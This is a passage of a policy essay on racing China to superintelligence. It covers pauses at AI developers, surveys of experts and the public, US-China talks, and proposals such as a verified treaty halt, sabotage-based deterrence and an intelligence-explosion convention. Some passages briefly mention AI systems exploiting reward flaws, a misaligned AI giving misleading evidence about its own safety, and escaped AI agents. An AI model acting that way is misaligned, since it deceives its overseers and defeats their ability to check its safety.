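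But these numbers are one researcher's judgement. The plans also differ in how much political support, computing power and staff go into safety, so the 68-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of extra time. A company that delayed for a year but spent the whole year on capabilities research would gain little safety from the delay. Greenblatt concludes that most effort should go into improving the odds under Plans C and D, which depend heavily on the staff and leaders of AI companies.

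How developers use a pause may matter as much as its length. During its delay, Anthropic has moved dozens of engineers from expanding model capabilities to safety, security and related work, and is moving more than 100 other employees. It now trains sensitive models on isolated computers to make the models harder to steal. OpenAI also spent much of its August pause on isolation and monitoring. These steps probably make accidents with current systems less likely and less harmful.

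Most of this is security work, though, and better security does not change a system's goals. OpenAI also says it is changing how it trains its models, for example to make them more honest about their actions and less inclined to exploit flaws in their rewards, but its announcement includes no before-and-after results. The pauses therefore show that extra time helps engineers fix known weaknesses, but not yet that it produces a system that would stay aligned as it became more capable.

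### Early and late delays

Some people who take misalignment seriously doubt that an early delay would help much, because useful safety research may need the most advanced models. Researchers can study a dangerous tendency only once a model has it, and better models can do more of the research themselves. OpenAI expects AI to do most security work soon, including defending against other AI. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, likewise expects well-built AI to be among the best defences against carelessly built AI.

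Suppose a safety team learns three times as much each week from next year's model as from this year's. It would then learn as much from a two-week delay next year as from a six-week delay now. A developer that could delay only once should therefore wait until next year to do so.

This argument helps in deciding when to delay, but it is a poor reason never to delay. A developer that saves its delay for the critical moment may also be unwilling to use it then. In the wargame Intelligence Rising, no leading team was willing to delay at that point. Early pauses at least give companies practice in stopping, and they allow some work that does not depend on the newest model, such as moving training to isolated computers.

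Relying on AI to do the research later is also risky because a misaligned AI may produce misleading evidence about its own safety. Anthropic acknowledges this in its policy, which calls for very high standards of evidence once AI does much of the work behind risk assessments. Human researchers would have to check results that arrive faster than they can read them, so they would need time at that stage too.

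The objection applies to some kinds of delay more than others. Because Anthropic postponed pretraining, its safety researchers must wait for a more capable model to study. During a waiting period after training, they can study the finished model before anyone uses it to build the next one. They can also study a model that is being held back from the public. On this argument, Anthropic would do better to extend its 14-day wait towards the 60 to 90 days that Amodei recommends than to postpone training again.

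### Companies and countries

Most of the haste so far comes from competition between companies. In its policy, Anthropic worries about other developers, whichever country they are in. Companies also want business customers and money from investors. Amodei cites authoritarian states as a reason not to stop AI development altogether, but he says commercial competition is driving a race to the bottom.

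He thinks competition can also improve safety, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". When someone joins Anthropic because of one of its safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few people do this, those companies become much more interested in the practice. He points out that after Anthropic committed to letting independent evaluators work inside the company, a White House accord called for similar steps across the industry.

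The timing fits Amodei's theory, but companies facing the same incidents and public pressure might have adopted similar precautions without copying one another. He also admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that leading speeds up the whole field. The company setting the example may therefore add to the haste it wants to reduce.

Fear of China cannot justify every rushed decision at an American company, because a company can get ahead of its American rivals without putting the United States further ahead of China. If OpenAI skips a month of testing to release a product before Anthropic, the United States does not gain a month on China, since it would have had Anthropic's model anyway. Over several years, however, competition between American companies probably does advance the American frontier as a whole. A China hawk might therefore welcome commercial rivalry in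 general and still want rules that stop companies from competing by cutting safety work.

A law that bound every American developer could remove much of this pressure without an agreement with Beijing. It would shrink the American lead but probably not eliminate it, according to ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*. Voluntary pauses can't remove the pressure in the same way, because each company has to guess how long its competitors will wait.

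## What experts and the public say in surveys

Swartz reports in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* that President Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and David Sacks have all argued that regulation could make the United States lose its lead in AI. Pollsters have asked Americans several times whether they would accept slower progress in return for safety, and most say they would. Surveys of AI researchers mostly cover the chance of a catastrophe rather than this tradeoff.

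### What AI researchers expect

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at top AI venues. *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* presents the project's latest survey, which was from December 2024 and had its results released in September 2026. The 1,489 people who estimated the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent and severe loss of human power gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

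The researchers disagree widely. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that the middle half of their answers ran from 1% to 25%. Differences of that size can reverse the decision to race. In Katzke and Futerman's example, the rival has a 20% chance of building superintelligence if the United States doesn't. If both countries would run the same risk of losing control, the earlier rule for building gives these thresholds.

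| Risk of losing control | How bad the rival's dominance must be for building to be better (loss of control = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1% | 0.04 |
| 10% | 0.44 |
| 25% | 1.33 |

Someone who puts the risk at 25% should oppose building even if Chinese dominance would be as bad as extinction, but at 1% they should favour building even if dominance would be only a twentieth as bad.

The survey answers are a rough substitute for the risk in that rule, though. The question covers every way AI could cause such a disaster, including people misusing an obedient system. The answers also depend on what each researcher expects governments to do. A reader of Hanania's article points out that some optimists may be expecting a ban or strict limits, in which case their low estimates aren't an argument against such measures. And a single overall probability doesn't show how much the risk would fall if developers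 took another year.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) describes the previous survey, conducted in 2023 with 2,778 respondents. Among the 1,321 who gave a probability for "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Across the whole survey, 68% thought good outcomes from advanced AI were more likely than bad ones, but 48% of these optimists gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance.

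Between the two surveys, the median doubled from 5% to 10% while the mean hardly moved. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can jump that far when fairly few of them change their minds. The later survey came before the incidents of 2026, so it doesn't measure researchers' reactions to them.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* objected to the framing of the 2023 question and linked the focus on extinction to the effective altruism movement. AI Impacts' *FAQ* says the project asked four versions of the question that year. Three had a median answer of 5% and one had a median of 10%, so the exact wording made little difference, although all four asked about something like extinction.

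Who answers a survey may matter more. Only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts contacted for the 2024 survey replied, and those with strong fears may have been more eager to do so. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) gives an extreme example of self-selection. Before a Harvard event on the subject, people who had chosen to attend gave a mean estimate of 50.5% on a question adapted from the 2023 survey. The study lists other possible reasons for the difference from that survey, including changed wording and more than two years of progress in AI.

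The news site Cybernews asked 103 researchers about policy in October 2026. Nearly 40% wanted to slow the most advanced systems, according to Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026), apparently about the same poll, reports that more than half favoured slowing or stopping. The sample is small, and researchers who want American companies to slow down may not want them to do so while China catches up.

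### Safety against speed

Pollsters have asked the American public to choose between AI safety and faster development more often than they have asked researchers. Gallup did so in 2025 with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank that wants the United States to stay ahead in AI. *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* (Vigers and Lall) reports that 80% of respondents wanted the government to keep safety rules even if AI developed more slowly. The sponsor had no obvious interest in that result, which makes it more credible.

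Other pollsters got similar answers. *Americans Want Companies to Pump the Brakes on AI* (The Daily Beast) covers a 2025 Axios Harris poll, and *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) covers a Fox News poll. The most recent is Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

| The choice | Safer | Faster | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Businesses should get AI right even if progress is slower, or advance rapidly (2025) | 77% | 23% | The Daily Beast |
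| The government should keep safety and data security rules even if AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as quickly as possible (2025) | 80% | 9% | Vigers and Lall |
| Develop AI carefully to manage risks, or rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China (December 2025) | About 80% | About 20% | Balara |
| Support or oppose independent safety standards even if they slow development (September 2026) | 86% | 9% | Quinnipiac University Poll |

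Of these polls, only Fox News's mentioned China, and it gave staying ahead as a reason to move fast without mentioning that the United States might lose its lead by being careful. Change Research, which polls mostly for Democratic and progressive clients, asked 2,702 registered voters in April 2026 whether they wanted stricter rules even if China might take the lead as a result. According to Swartz, a majority did, and more Republicans supported regulation than opposed it.

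Most Americans also want the United States to lead in AI. In the Gallup survey, 79% thought it important for the country to have more advanced AI than others. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), based on a June survey of 3,488 adults, found that 43% considered American leadership extremely or very important and 34% somewhat important. A majority of voters polled by Change Research in March 2025 supported slowing China's AI development. Many people evidently want both a lead and strict safety rules.

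Older people are more likely than younger people both to value leadership in AI and to worry about the technology. In Pew's survey, 56% of people aged 65 and over considered leadership extremely or very important, compared with 26% of those under 30. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) found that 73% of likely voters aged 65 and over were more concerned than excited about AI, compared with 41% of those aged 18 to 34. Republicans care more about leading than Democrats do, but are somewhat less worried.

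### How wording changes the answers

The AI Policy Institute, which favours regulation, polled 1,007 likely voters online in June 2026. It asked about the same policies several times with different alternatives, and support for a ban depended heavily on the alternative. When the alternative was no regulation, 63% chose a ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proved them safe, and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative was mandatory safety standards, only 21% chose a ban and 66% chose the standards.

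Polls that offer no alternative need careful reading. In September 2026 the progressive firm Data for Progress described to likely voters a bill that would pause advanced AI and permanently ban superintelligence. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* reports that 68% supported it and 25% opposed it. Some of them would probably have preferred safety standards if the pollster had offered them. When Quinnipiac gave people four options the same month, 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down.

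Naming China can shift answers the other way. America's New Majority Project, a conservative polling group, asked whether the greater risk to American safety was the Chinese Communist Party leading the world in AI or the United States developing AI rapidly. More people chose Chinese leadership. In its advice on using the result, the group says the threat of Chinese leadership can soften support for restrictions, but concedes that rapid development remains a minority position. The question named the rival but left out what could go wrong with rapid development.

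But people don't always favour speed when a survey question mentions China. The AI Policy Institute asked a similar question in June 2024, and 75% of both Republicans and Democrats preferred a careful approach over racing China, according to Time.

Quinnipiac found that 73% of Americans were very or somewhat concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. In the AI Policy Institute's poll, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can show they can control it. People tend to agree with reasonable-sounding statements, and this one mentioned no downside, so 82% probably overstates how many would insist on the condition if China refused to adopt it.

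Some people who fear AI also worry more about misuse than misalignment. In the Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about autonomous AI agents. Most of the researchers in the Cybernews poll also thought the main dangers came from how people would use AI. A dictator with an obedient superintelligence would be an extreme case of such misuse, so these findings give China hawks some support too. However, respondents may have been thinking of criminals or American companies.

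A poll that Public First conducted for Politico from 13 to 15 September 2026 comes closest to covering both dangers. It had separate questions about the destruction of humanity and about falling behind other countries. In the United States, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Yet almost half of Trump voters said the country must not fall behind, even if staying ahead meant taking risks, according to Digi24's *Panica legată de Inteligența Artificială se răspândește la nivel global*.

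None of these questions directly compares authoritarian dominance with loss of control. Some respondents may take "falling behind" to mean a weaker technology industry, while others may take it to mean permanent Chinese rule. A fair question would describe authoritarian dominance and loss of control equally vividly and give a probability for each, but it would be long, and many respondents might not believe the probabilities.

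### Countries outside the race

The Politico poll also covered Britain, Canada, France, Germany and Spain, with more than 2,000 people in each country. Between 45% and 51% in the six countries wanted a pause in AI development, and between 31% and 40% wanted it to continue, according to Irtafax's *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*. In Canada and Britain, 53% would let their country fall behind others technologically for the sake of safety. That is well below the figure of about 80% in the American polls that mentioned only slower development, which suggests that support for caution shrinks when the drawback is clearer. The comparison is loose because the countries and questions differ.

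Britons and Canadians also have less to give up, since neither country is in a position to build superintelligence first. Their answers are better evidence of how they want the leading countries to behave than of what they would choose in America's place. Polls also can't settle whether a government is entitled to expose them to the risk without their consent.

A larger Public First survey, of more than 18,000 people in 15 countries, asked whether the United States or China dominates AI. *People around the world see a winner on AI* reports that people in 11 countries, including Britain, Canada and France, named China. Just over half of the Americans named their own country. In the Pew survey, only 12% of Americans said the United States was more advanced than China, while 36% said China was. Pew also offered "equal" and "not sure" as answers, and half of the Americans chose one of them. The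 word "dominant" may also have made people think of rich companies, whereas Pew asked about developing AI. Many people probably have no firm view of who is ahead.

None of the polls about choosing between safety and a lead in AI included people in China. Their answers would help show whether the Chinese public would support a government slowdown, though the government doesn't have to win an election to keep racing.

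### How firm the answers are

Americans might stop preferring safety if they saw a believable report that China was about to win. The Pew figures are mildly reassuring, because far more Americans already think China is ahead than think the United States is, and pollsters still find majorities for caution. But a vague impression that China has better AI is much less frightening than news that a Chinese laboratory is weeks from superintelligence, which could alarm Americans as the supposed Soviet lead in missiles once did. Pollsters could test this by showing such a report to a random half of their respondents before asking all of them about this preference.

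Alarming news about AI may have raised support for caution. The Politico poll began the day after Amodei called for a slowdown, and soon after an Anthropic researcher resigned with a public warning. Neil Chilson, who works on AI policy at the Abundance Institute, told Politico that people have heard frightening stories about AI but haven't yet felt its benefits. He expects their fear to ease as they experience those benefits. Gallup's figures partly fit his view. Among people who wanted the fastest possible development, 56% trusted AI at least somewhat, compared with 30% of those who wanted to keep the rules. But recent news doesn't fully explain the public's mood. In September, 53% of Americans told Quinnipiac that AI would do more harm than good in their daily lives, nearly the same share as in March, before the summer's incidents.

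A more basic weakness of researchers' estimates is that there are no past cases to learn from. The 2023 survey team warned that experts' predictions "should not be seen as a reliable guide to objective truth", according to Gizmodo's *Researchers Say There’s a 5% Chance That AI Will Cause Human Extinction*.

Short-term forecasts are easier to check. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, respondents predicted the longest software task, measured by the time a human expert would need, that AI could complete with 80% success by the end of 2026. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) and 3 among the public. The three groups disagreed much more about when AI would manage eight-hour tasks, with medians of 2030 for experts, 2028 for superforecasters and 2037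 for the public. METR's tests can show who was right about software, but that would be little evidence that someone can predict whether a superintelligence will obey its makers or how China would use an obedient one.

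## Attempts and proposals to slow down together

The case for racing is much weaker if the United States and China can hold each other to a slowdown. The two governments have discussed AI since 2024, but by late November 2026 neither had agreed to limit AI development.

### What the two governments have agreed

At the first official talks on AI between the United States and China, in Geneva in May 2024, Chinese delegates turned the conversation from runaway AI to American export controls. That November, Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreement did not affect how either country develops AI.

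Contacts revived in spring 2026, after Anthropic's Claude Mythos showed how good AI had become at finding software flaws. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Donald Trump and Xi agreed on the incident channel and on a dialogue that would meet by November at their Washington summit in September. Trump ruled out a slowdown at the same time, saying that the United States is "not going to be putting on brakes" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*). He thought China wanted to stop American progress because the United States was at least a year ahead, and he did not want to share American work.

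If Trump is right about the lead, the United States could delay for several months and still be ahead. He instead treated the lead as a reason not to cooperate, which is evidence against the hope that whoever is ahead will use some of their extra time to work on safety.

In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the dialogue to let the two sides exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in control of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Better testing might help both countries notice a misaligned model, but the exchange would not require either to stop training it.

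Trump and Xi met again on 19 November at the APEC summit in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks includes this. Xi called for coordination to keep AI under human control, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. Trump favoured at least minimal safeguards. Asked what those would be, he said he and Xi had not discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*. It is unclear whether officials also held a separate round of the dialogue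 in November.

The two governments now talk regularly, and their promises cover more than nuclear weapons. But nobody can check compliance with a promise that has no text or definitions. At the same summit, Trump opposed any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle superintelligence.

American politics may change faster than Trump's position. Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November, and one Democratic representative, Yassamin Ansari, has called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But an economist quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* thinks the election result makes it harder for Trump to keep his promises to China.

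### Why each side might suspect a trap

Three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese companies from using advanced American chips through data centres in other countries. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected. If Washington then proposed a cap on computing power, Chinese officials could reasonably suspect that it wanted to preserve its lead, because it is already trying to reduce China's computing power.

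Trump suspects the reverse, that China wants a slowdown to catch up. Both suspicions could be partly right. A halt would leave the United States with better models and more chips to run them on, but it would also take away its chance to extend its lead.

If the two countries are in a trust dilemma, each mainly needs assurance about the other, and the designs below offer it in different ways.

| Design | What states watch | Who enforces it | What happens on a breach |
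|---|---|---|---|
| Verified halt | Chips, data centres, training runs and research | The United States and China, partly through a joint inspectorate | Extra monitoring and sanctions, with force as a last resort |
| Deterrence by sabotage | Signs that a rival is close to a dangerous breakthrough | Each state, against its rivals | Covert sabotage, then open attack |
| Convention on the intelligence explosion | Technical and economic signs that an explosion is starting | Mainly the United States, by pausing its own work | A country that keeps going loses its seat, but the plan sets no penalty for the United States |

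*AI 2040*'s Plan A is a softer relative of the verified halt, since it allows some supervised progress.

### A verified halt

The most detailed proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky and Soares work. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty that would stop the development of more capable general AI, possibly for decades. People could keep using existing models, and developers could still build specialised systems for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.

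The draft limits how many arithmetic operations a developer may use to train a model. Anyone could train with up to 10²² operations without permission. Between 10²² and 10²⁴, developers would need approval, and above 10²⁴ training would be illegal. The cap for further training of existing models would be 10²³. Some existing models took more operations than these limits allow. DeepSeek's R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴, and GPT-4, released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵.

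To get approval to train a model, a developer would show inspectors its code and data. An American and a Chinese inspector, both present at the data centre, would have to agree in writing before training began. The developer could use only techniques on an approved list, and inspectors could not take data away. If the model showed worrying abilities during training, the inspectorate could order a pause.

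An executive council, at first just the United States and China, would oversee the inspectorate and decide by consensus. The inspectorate's director could tighten the limits in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the council approved it.

Under the treaty described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), a state suspected of a breach would have five days to respond to an inquiry. If the council confirmed the violation, it could demand more monitoring, require the state to give up hardware or call for sanctions. States could also freeze assets, refuse visas or appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, or in an emergency, they could launch a narrow cyber or military attack on the facility, but would have to stop once the dangerous work stopped. A state leaving the treaty would have to give 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the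 means to build superintelligence.

This works better against a small country than against China or the United States, the two main parties. Because the council decides by consensus, either of them could veto a surprise inspection of its own sites. A veto would look suspicious, and under the draft, both countries are expected to keep gathering their own intelligence. But if one of them cheated, the other would have to rely mostly on its own sanctions or armed forces.

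### Finding chips and data centres

Inspectors would concentrate on hardware because software is easy to copy and hide. Nvidia designs most AI chips, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them with machines that only the Dutch company ASML builds. Inspectors could therefore track new chips from the factory. Taiwan could accept inspections without signing the treaty, through a separate arrangement like the one it already has for its nuclear facilities.

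Chips that companies have already bought are harder to find. Scher and colleagues propose finding them by combining sales records, compulsory declarations, intelligence, informants, electricity data and surprise inspections. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, into a monitored data centre. Inspectors there would check whether the chips were running existing models or training new ones. They would need regular physical access at first, though tamper-resistant devices on the chips might later do some of the checking.

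A rough calculation shows what each method could catch. It assumes that every H100 draws 700 watts and runs at half its top speed.

| Secret cluster | Power drawn by the chips | Time to reach the 10²⁴ limit | Time to reach 100 times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 H100s | 11 kilowatts | 4 years | 400 years |
| 1,000 H100s | 0.7 megawatts | 23 days | 6 years |
| 100,000 H100s | 70 megawatts | 6 hours | 23 days |

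Electricity records and satellites would probably reveal a site with 100,000 chips. A thousand chips use too little power to stand out, so inspectors would need to know where the chips had gone, which may be difficult. American prosecutors say smugglers diverted $2.5 billion of servers to China, equivalent to about 80,000 H100s at the price above. Spreading that many chips over many small sites would make them harder to spot, but it would also make training one large model slower and more complicated.

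Surprise inspections would help investigate specific suspicions. A country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the council's decision, and officials could search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime. The draft limits these inspections to 20 per country per year.

### Better algorithms

Limits on computing power become less effective as algorithms improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. After three years, a developer would need one twenty-seventh as much. The 16 chips that anyone may own under their proposal could then match a model trained today with 10²⁴ operations in 54 days instead of four years. If this continued, inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which they consider both wrong and impractical.

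Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed by a factor of about seven on its own, and inspectors might have little warning of a similar discovery.

The draft therefore bans research that would make general AI much more capable or much cheaper to train. Inspectors would check compliance by interviewing researchers, tracking where they worked and placing auditors in some organisations. Informants and their families could get asylum abroad. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for intelligence agencies to follow many of them.

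The ban on research is the least convincing part of the plan. Others would notice if researchers left to staff a large secret laboratory, but Scher and colleagues admit that a handful of researchers with ordinary computers could pursue a new approach to AI unseen. A ban would still slow the field and make a secret breakthrough less likely, because researchers could no longer publish their results or build openly on one another's work.

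The draft may also have come too late to achieve its aim of stopping AI development before AI can automate AI research. A system with that ability could look for better algorithms without a large new training run, so inspectors would also have to control how people use existing models, which is more intrusive. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues thought the treaty would work if governments adopted it immediately. A year later, AI already does much of the work of building new models at Anthropic. A treaty signed today would probably need rules on using AI for research, which the 2025 draft lacks.

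### Objections to a halt

Countries outside the treaty might keep developing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, the next country would probably need a couple of years. They expect the two powers could persuade most other countries to join and keep chips from the rest. MIRI also argues, in a later reply to critics, that a coalition can be effective without every country if it controls advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. This is plausible while the chip supply chain is so concentrated, but less so if China builds its own supply chain.

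American hawks can object that the treaty gives up the country's lead, and Scher and colleagues concede that it does. They think a 10% chance of extinction justifies giving it up. A hawk who regards Chinese dominance as almost as bad as extinction can agree, provided the treaty actually stops China.

The reply to Chinese suspicion is that China would have the same veto and inspection rights as the United States. That is a better offer than Aschenbrenner's, in which the winner sets terms for everyone else. But the inspectorate would have to pass everything it learned to both governments, so each would be giving the other's intelligence officers a view of its most important data centres. The United States might make the bargain more credible by offering to relax chip controls for monitored Chinese data centres, though this would leave China with more chips if the treaty collapsed.

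Others fear that monitoring of chips and researchers would help authoritarian governments. Scher and colleagues accept some of that risk but consider a race worse, because it could leave one to ten people in control of an obedient superintelligence.

MIRI also accepts that governments will not sign such a treaty soon, so it suggests reaching it in stages. The two countries would first promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure, and count their own chips. In the second stage, they would open secure channels between senior officials and warn each other of large training runs. They would negotiate limits only after that. The incident channel agreed in September resembles part of the second stage. Neither country has promised to warn the other before it trains a large model. Such a promise would be a modest next step and would not require either to slow down.

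### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang's *Superintelligence Strategy* aims to keep the peace without depending on a treaty. It relies on the threat of attack by a rival, which Katzke and Futerman treat as a reason not to race. If every state expects its rivals to wreck any bid for dominance, none has much reason to make one. Hendrycks and his co-authors call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

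States would watch for projects that could upset the balance of power. Hendrycks's example of a red line is a fleet of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research. A rival that detected such a project would start with covert sabotage, such as spoiling a training run. If that failed, it could escalate to open cyberattacks, then to physical attacks on data centres, and finally to wider hostilities. Delaney's *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence* includes power supplies among the possible targets. The threat of attack might also persuade a state to admit inspectors to show that it had not crossed the line.

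MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), which gives its author's views and not necessarily the institute's, tests the proposal against conditions for successful deterrence drawn partly from the work of RAND political scientist Michael Mazarr. A state must be able to tell when its rival crosses a red line, and the rival must believe that the state can and will carry out its threat.

The red line is hard to see because companies automate research a little at a time, so no single step clearly justifies an attack. A model that is better at ordinary programming is probably better at AI research too, and even its developers cannot reliably predict what it will be able to do. Hendrycks answers that an automated research project would take months and that rivals could detect and disrupt it. The essay replies that the project might go faster, and that waiting until it has begun leaves little room for error.

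Inspections would help, but the argument for getting them is circular. A state needs a credible threat of punishment to get inspectors admitted, but the threat isn't credible unless inspectors are already there to detect breaches.

Sabotage may also do too little damage. The Stuxnet computer worm, used to sabotage Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. AI developers save copies of their models during training, so they can go back to an earlier one. One author had watched teams sabotage each other in tabletop exercises about the AI race, and had only seen them slow AI development, never stop it. A state that expects to dominate the world may accept a delay. To deter it, the rival would have to threaten much broader attacks, which could start the war that deterrence is supposed to prevent.

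These are strong objections to MAIM as a way of stopping AI, but they matter less if the aim is to gain time. Sabotage is still a poor way to gain time for alignment, because engineers under attack would spend much of that time on repairs and security, and their government would have good reason to hide the project from outsiders who might notice that its AI was misaligned.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) reply to critics that no superpower would remain passive while a rival turned its lead in AI into an insurmountable advantage. If they are right, states will threaten sabotage whether or not anyone recommends it, and the practical question is how to make the threats less dangerous. *Refining MAIM* accepts much of this but proposes moving the red line to something visible from outside, such as the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing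 power in large data centres.

That change would make MAIM similar to MIRI's treaty, which also permits attacks on data centres. Under the treaty, however, states would agree beforehand on what is forbidden, and would normally try inspections and sanctions before attacking.

### A convention at the critical moment

*A global convention to govern the intelligence explosion*, by the philosopher William MacAskill, proposes a much shorter pause. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* dates the paper to January 2026. The United States would promise to pause frontier AI development for one month once an intelligence explosion was about to begin. Experts would decide when that point had come, guided by measures of AI ability, investment in AI and economic change.

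During that month, delegates would draft treaties on problems that existing law barely covers. They would consider whether to restrict AI further, how much to spend on safety, who should have access to superintelligence, and how to protect democracy once machines can replace soldiers and police. Any other country could send delegates if it verifiably paused too and did not try to steal American models. MacAskill expects the United States to have the final say, much as it wrote most of the United Nations Charter.

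The plan includes few ways to enforce the pause. A country that kept developing AI would lose its place at the convention, but if the United States broke its promise, other states would have only their existing means of pressure, such as refusing to supply essential equipment. MacAskill wants the pause to come early enough for such threats to still work. He also suggests that AI researchers could agree to stop working if the government broke its word.

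Anthropic has already delayed its next model by at least six weeks, but a one-month pause would matter more when AI is improving quickly. At Agent-4's pace in *AI 2027*, it would postpone about four years of ordinary progress. By then, delegates could also use better AI to help them deliberate, and political leaders would have clearer evidence that the danger was real. MacAskill expects the leading country to be more than a month ahead, so it should lose little by pausing. He grants that rivals would have an extra month to steal its models.

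The critical moment may be hard to recognise. METR found that AI has nearly doubled the speed of improvement at Anthropic, which could be an early sign of an intelligence explosion or just a useful gain in productivity. If the experts called the convention too early, politicians might dismiss it as a false alarm. If AI improved within days or weeks, the experts might call it too late.

A month is also far too short to solve alignment. The convention would help mainly if delegates used it to agree on a longer pause, which would require much of the inspection system in MIRI's draft. Governments would have to build that system beforehand, because nobody could find and register the world's AI chips in a month.

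Another objection is that the United States might ignore any treaty once superintelligence had made it strong enough to do so. MacAskill replies that the United States might keep its word anyway, and that delegates could require that all further development take place within an international project, which would give other countries some control over the technology. Those countries would have to secure that control before the American lead became decisive, while they could still refuse to cooperate.

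## Whether one state may impose the risk on the rest of the world

About 96% of the world's people live outside the United States, and hardly any of them can vote there. An American company that lost control of a superintelligence would endanger all of them. A Chinese company could do the same, and China's own citizens cannot vote their government out. With about 8.2 billion people alive, even a 1% chance of extinction means 82 million expected deaths, about 79 million of them outside the United States. Racing may therefore seem a reasonable risk to the country doing it and still be unfair to everyone else.

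### Consent, compensation and benefits

The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks people have a right not to be endangered by others. He does not treat this right as absolute, because then nobody could drive a car. He thinks exposing someone to a risk is acceptable only if it is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. Driving roughly meets this condition, because drivers endanger one another and all of them get to travel.

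It is hard to see how the risk that a race to superintelligence imposes on the rest of the world could be justified. The race would endanger a farmer in Kenya, who poses no comparable risk to Americans. She might gain a great deal if the technology worked, but the winning state and its companies would benefit first and decide how much to share. She could probably get the same benefits more safely from slower development, unless she is too old or ill to wait.

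People often tolerate a dangerous factory nearby partly because its owner would have to pay for an accident. Human extinction would leave nobody to pay or receive compensation. Even for much smaller harms, *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (Tran, 2026) finds that the rules on compensation for AI damage across borders are underdeveloped. Walton's *Duties Owed* proposes making states liable for minor cyberattacks they sponsor, on the model of liability for cross-border environmental damage. A similar rule might cover damage by an escaped AI agent to a foreign company's network. A state could compensate people for the risk of extinction only in advance, and the bargain would be fair only if they could refuse it.

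Democratic approval at home does not entitle a government to impose the risk on people in other countries, such as Kenya, just as a town cannot vote itself the right to build a weak dam above another town. An election can authorise a government to take risks only with its own voters, who live with the result and can remove the government.

Governments often endanger foreigners with carbon emissions, nuclear arsenals and virus laboratories without holding a global vote first. Requiring everyone's consent would also give each of 8.2 billion people a veto. This is a good reason to reject unanimous consent as the test, but it does not follow that a government may impose any risk it likes. A government may also lack its own citizens' approval. Most Americans tell pollsters they prefer caution, and Katzke and Futerman expect a race to take place in secret and therefore without public input.

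### Self-defence and the danger of holding back

A racing government can answer that none of its options is harmless. If the United States holds back and China builds superintelligence, the Kenyan farmer faces the risk that China loses control of it, and if China keeps control, she may live under Chinese dominance. The American government can also claim to be defending itself and protecting other democracies that would suffer under the same dominance. Each claim must meet the usual conditions for endangering innocent people.

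| Justification | Is racing necessary? | Is the risk proportionate? | Have the alternatives run out? |
|---|---|---|---|
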